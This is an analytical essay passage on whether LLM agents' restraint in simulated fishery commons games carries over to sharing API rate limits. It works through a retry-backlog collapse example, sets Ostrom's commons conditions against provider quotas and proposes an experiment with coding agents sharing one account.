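Restraint can also be harmful, because unused capacity is lost. Taking half of what is there is a good rule for the fishery. It also works for the token bucket, where it yields 600 units. On a cluster that offers 50 units of processor time each period, the rule leaves half of that time unused and yields 300. With the budget, it spends 300 units in the first period and more than 90 percent of the total in the first four. An agent that had learned to preserve fish would therefore need to recognise which kind of supply it was using for its training to help.

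Under their published rules, providers also tend to give heavier users higher limits. Anthropic lets organisations move to higher limits over time as they use the API, and OpenAI raises limits automatically when a customer's total credit purchases reach certain amounts. Google Cloud bases its thresholds on spending, so if a customer used less and its monthly spending fell from $300 to $200, its threshold for each Gemini Pro model would presumably later drop from 1 million tokens a minute to 500,000.

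Anthropic's 2025 weekly limits are an exception, but a provider can reverse a cut by buying more machines, while no comparable purchase can restore a fish stock that has reached zero.

An account holder can cap each team's usage or queue requests instead of relying on agents' restraint. A model that always requests too much may therefore be a serious danger to a simulated lake but only a nuisance where a scheduler limits usage. Willis and colleagues present their results as signs of risk and of differences between models, not as precise predictions of real use.

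### When a rate limit can collapse

A rate limit comes closer to a fishery when failed requests use up part of the supply. Suppose a bucket is empty and gains 50 credits for each period. An accepted request uses one credit, and a refused one uses a tenth of a credit. Agents make 45 new requests each period and resend every refused request in the next. If they make A attempts in total and A is more than 50, the number accepted, a, satisfies

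a + 0.1(A − a) = 50, and so a = (50 − 0.1A)/0.9.

The table shows what happens to the backlog of refused requests.

| Backlog at the start | Attempts | Accepted | Backlog afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 75 | 47.2 | 27.8 |
| 50 | 95 | 45 | 50 |
| 100 | 145 | 39.4 | 105.6 |

The agents can clear a backlog below 50 requests, but one above 50 grows every period, even though the 45 new requests alone would fit within the refill. Once attempts reach 500 a period, refusals use up all 50 credits and no request succeeds. As in a fishery, a short spell of overuse can leave the group with much less for a long time.

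Such a collapse happens only if refusals use supply, agents keep resending, and the backlog passes the tipping point. If refusals used no supply, the bucket would accept 50 requests each period and any backlog would shrink by five. Even past the tipping point, the bucket recovers once the agents stop resending, unlike an empty lake, which stays empty even if the fishers stop fishing.

OpenAI's limits meet the first condition, but the company advises developers to cap the number of retries and the total time spent on them. In this example, if agents gave up after one retry, they could make at most 90 attempts a period once the surge had passed. That is below the tipping point of 95, so service would recover, although some requests would fail permanently.

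### Ostrom's conditions and automatic limits

Ostrom studied mountain pastures, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations. In 1990 she described eight conditions that the ones that lasted had in common. The table compares these conditions with what an API provider typically supplies.

| Ostrom's condition | Supplied by the provider | Left to users |
|---|---|---|
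| Clear boundaries | Accounts and keys that exclude outsiders | Deciding which agents may use a key |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Separate limits by model and type of use | Putting urgent or valuable tasks first |
| A say in the rules for those affected | A way to request higher limits | Agreeing on shares within the account |
| Monitoring | Exact counts of requests and tokens | Finding out which agent caused a shortage |
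| Penalties that grow with repeated offences | Refusals | Warnings, then smaller shares |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Customer support | Disputes between teams |
| Freedom for users to make their own rules | Lower limits that customers can set | Any finer rules |
| Several levels of organisation | Organisation, project and sometimes key | Agents, subagents and tasks |

Providers do best at setting boundaries and monitoring use, which are expensive in a forest or fishery. A meter counts every token, so nobody has to patrol. OpenAI offers a monthly spend limit for individual API keys, so an owner can set a separate budget for each agent by giving it its own key.

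Boundaries are less clear in a provider's pool. Google Cloud serves requests from one worldwide pool or from separate regional ones, depending on which address the customer sends them to. A customer whose data must stay in Europe therefore competes for a smaller pool, but still can't tell who it is competing with.

Monitoring also has a different purpose in Ostrom's cases. The monitors were often users themselves or answered to the users, and people kept to the rules partly because they could see that others did too. An API refusal goes only to the client that exceeded the limit, so it doesn't reassure anyone else. It is also a weak penalty, since a client that exceeds a limit every minute usually gets the same error as a first-time offender. The automatic slowdowns and pauses that Reid and colleagues recommend depend on the group's total use, not on who caused the problem.

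A provider can keep its service running without satisfying all eight of Ostrom's conditions, because they explain how users can manage a shared resource without an outside enforcer, and the provider is an outside enforcer. The missing conditions matter more within an account. A provider's meter can keep two departments from exceeding their joint limit, but it can't be used to determine which department has the better claim to the quota.

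Experiments by Rehm suggest that enforcement alone won't settle such questions. In his shrinking fishery, which can't feed all five agents, giving one agent the power to pass laws without a vote raised the share of runs without starvation from 2.5 to 15 percent, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Starting the group with a treasury of 100 units raised the share to 27.5 percent, and in ten of the 11 successful runs all five agents stayed in the group. The agents still had to pass laws to distribute the money. An organisation could create a similar reserve by holding back part of its monthly budget, which would make it easier to help one team without taking from another.

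A different weakness of letting agents vote on their own quotas is that the form of a rule can change their votes. Rehm gave agents different forms of the same law for removing a member. They approved it 8 percent of the time when the preview named the member who would be removed immediately, and 55 percent of the time when the removal would come later. Showing them the law's full code didn't close the gap. Agents might likewise reject a cut to one team's quota today but accept a rule that would make the same cut next week.

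### A better experiment

A better test would measure the same models in a fishery game and on a working API, then check whether one result predicts the other. Twelve models might be enough to start. Each would first play the fishery game at several levels of scarcity, because a model that simply takes what it needs looks restrained when fish are plentiful and greedy when they are scarce.

In the second part, 24 coding agents, four for each of six owners, would share one account on a server. The researchers would run the server themselves so that they know its exact capacity. The agents would fix real software bugs, and researchers could check the fixes with automated tests. The tasks would differ in value and deadline. In each session, one owner's agents would use one of the 12 models, while the other owners' agents would use a mix of models that stays the same across sessions, so that differences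 between sessions reflect the model under test.

The account would have separate limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens, as well as a spending cap for the session. In some sessions, agents working at full speed would need 1.3 times the tightest limit. In others they would need only 0.7 times that limit, so holding back would gain nothing. The second setting matters because agents that are too cautious lose out when sharing a server, which rarely happens in a fishery.

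Agents would send calls whenever their work required them, rather than all at once, as in the monthly harvest. Reports of the remaining allowance would arrive immediately, 10 seconds late or a minute late. Delay can change which information agents rely on. When Ezaki and colleagues cut the delay in their status report from two rounds to one, evidence of another agent's success had much less influence on agents' choice of server.

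The researchers would run each set of tasks under two forms of ownership. In one, each of the six owners would reward only their own agents' work. In the other, a single owner would tell all 24 agents to maximise the total value of completed tasks. Problems that disappeared under a single owner would suggest a conflict of interest, and any that remained would suggest poor coordination or planning.

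Comparing three versions of the limit would show how much renewal matters. The first would refill at a constant rate and ignore refused requests. The second would count refused requests, and the third would cut the refill after heavy use. Everything else would stay the same, including what the agents know about the rules.

The results would mean little without baselines. In the simplest, the agents' software would retry with exponential backoff and jitter, and the models would receive no information about other users. In another, a scheduler would use dominant resource fairness to divide the three per-minute limits among the six owners. It would treat all tasks as equally valuable, so agents that let urgent work go first could in principle do better. Ezaki and colleagues propose also comparing an AI coordinator with a simple scheduler when both receive the same delayed information and try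 to complete as many jobs as possible by the deadline.

The main measure would be the value of tasks finished on time. The researchers would also record how much capacity sat idle while agents waited, how many tokens went to repeated work, and how much the worst-served owner's tasks slowed down. They would have to treat each session as one observation because the 24 agents affect each other. They would also have to repeat sessions on different days, because identical prompts gave Ezaki and colleagues different results at different times.

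### What the results would mean

If the models that preserved the lake in fishery games also left more capacity for other owners when an API was overloaded, without leaving it idle when there was plenty, that would suggest that their behavior in the games carries over to APIs. Researchers would first have to account for how well each model does the tasks alone, since a more capable model might do better at both. With 12 models, a simple correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The evidence would be stronger if a prompt that helped in the fishery also increased the total value of work completed on the API.

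A correlation near zero would count against transfer, although 12 models are too few to rule out a weak relationship. A negative correlation would be worse, because the models best at saving fish would tend to waste more computing time. Transfer would also matter little if ordinary backoff brought every model close to the result under dominant resource fairness. The fishery game might still reveal something about the models' dispositions, but developers wouldn't need that information to share an API.

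The most likely result seems to be that the fishery scores predict behaviour only when refusals count toward the limit or the provider cuts the refill after heavy use, because those are the two versions in which taking too much now reduces what the group can get done later.
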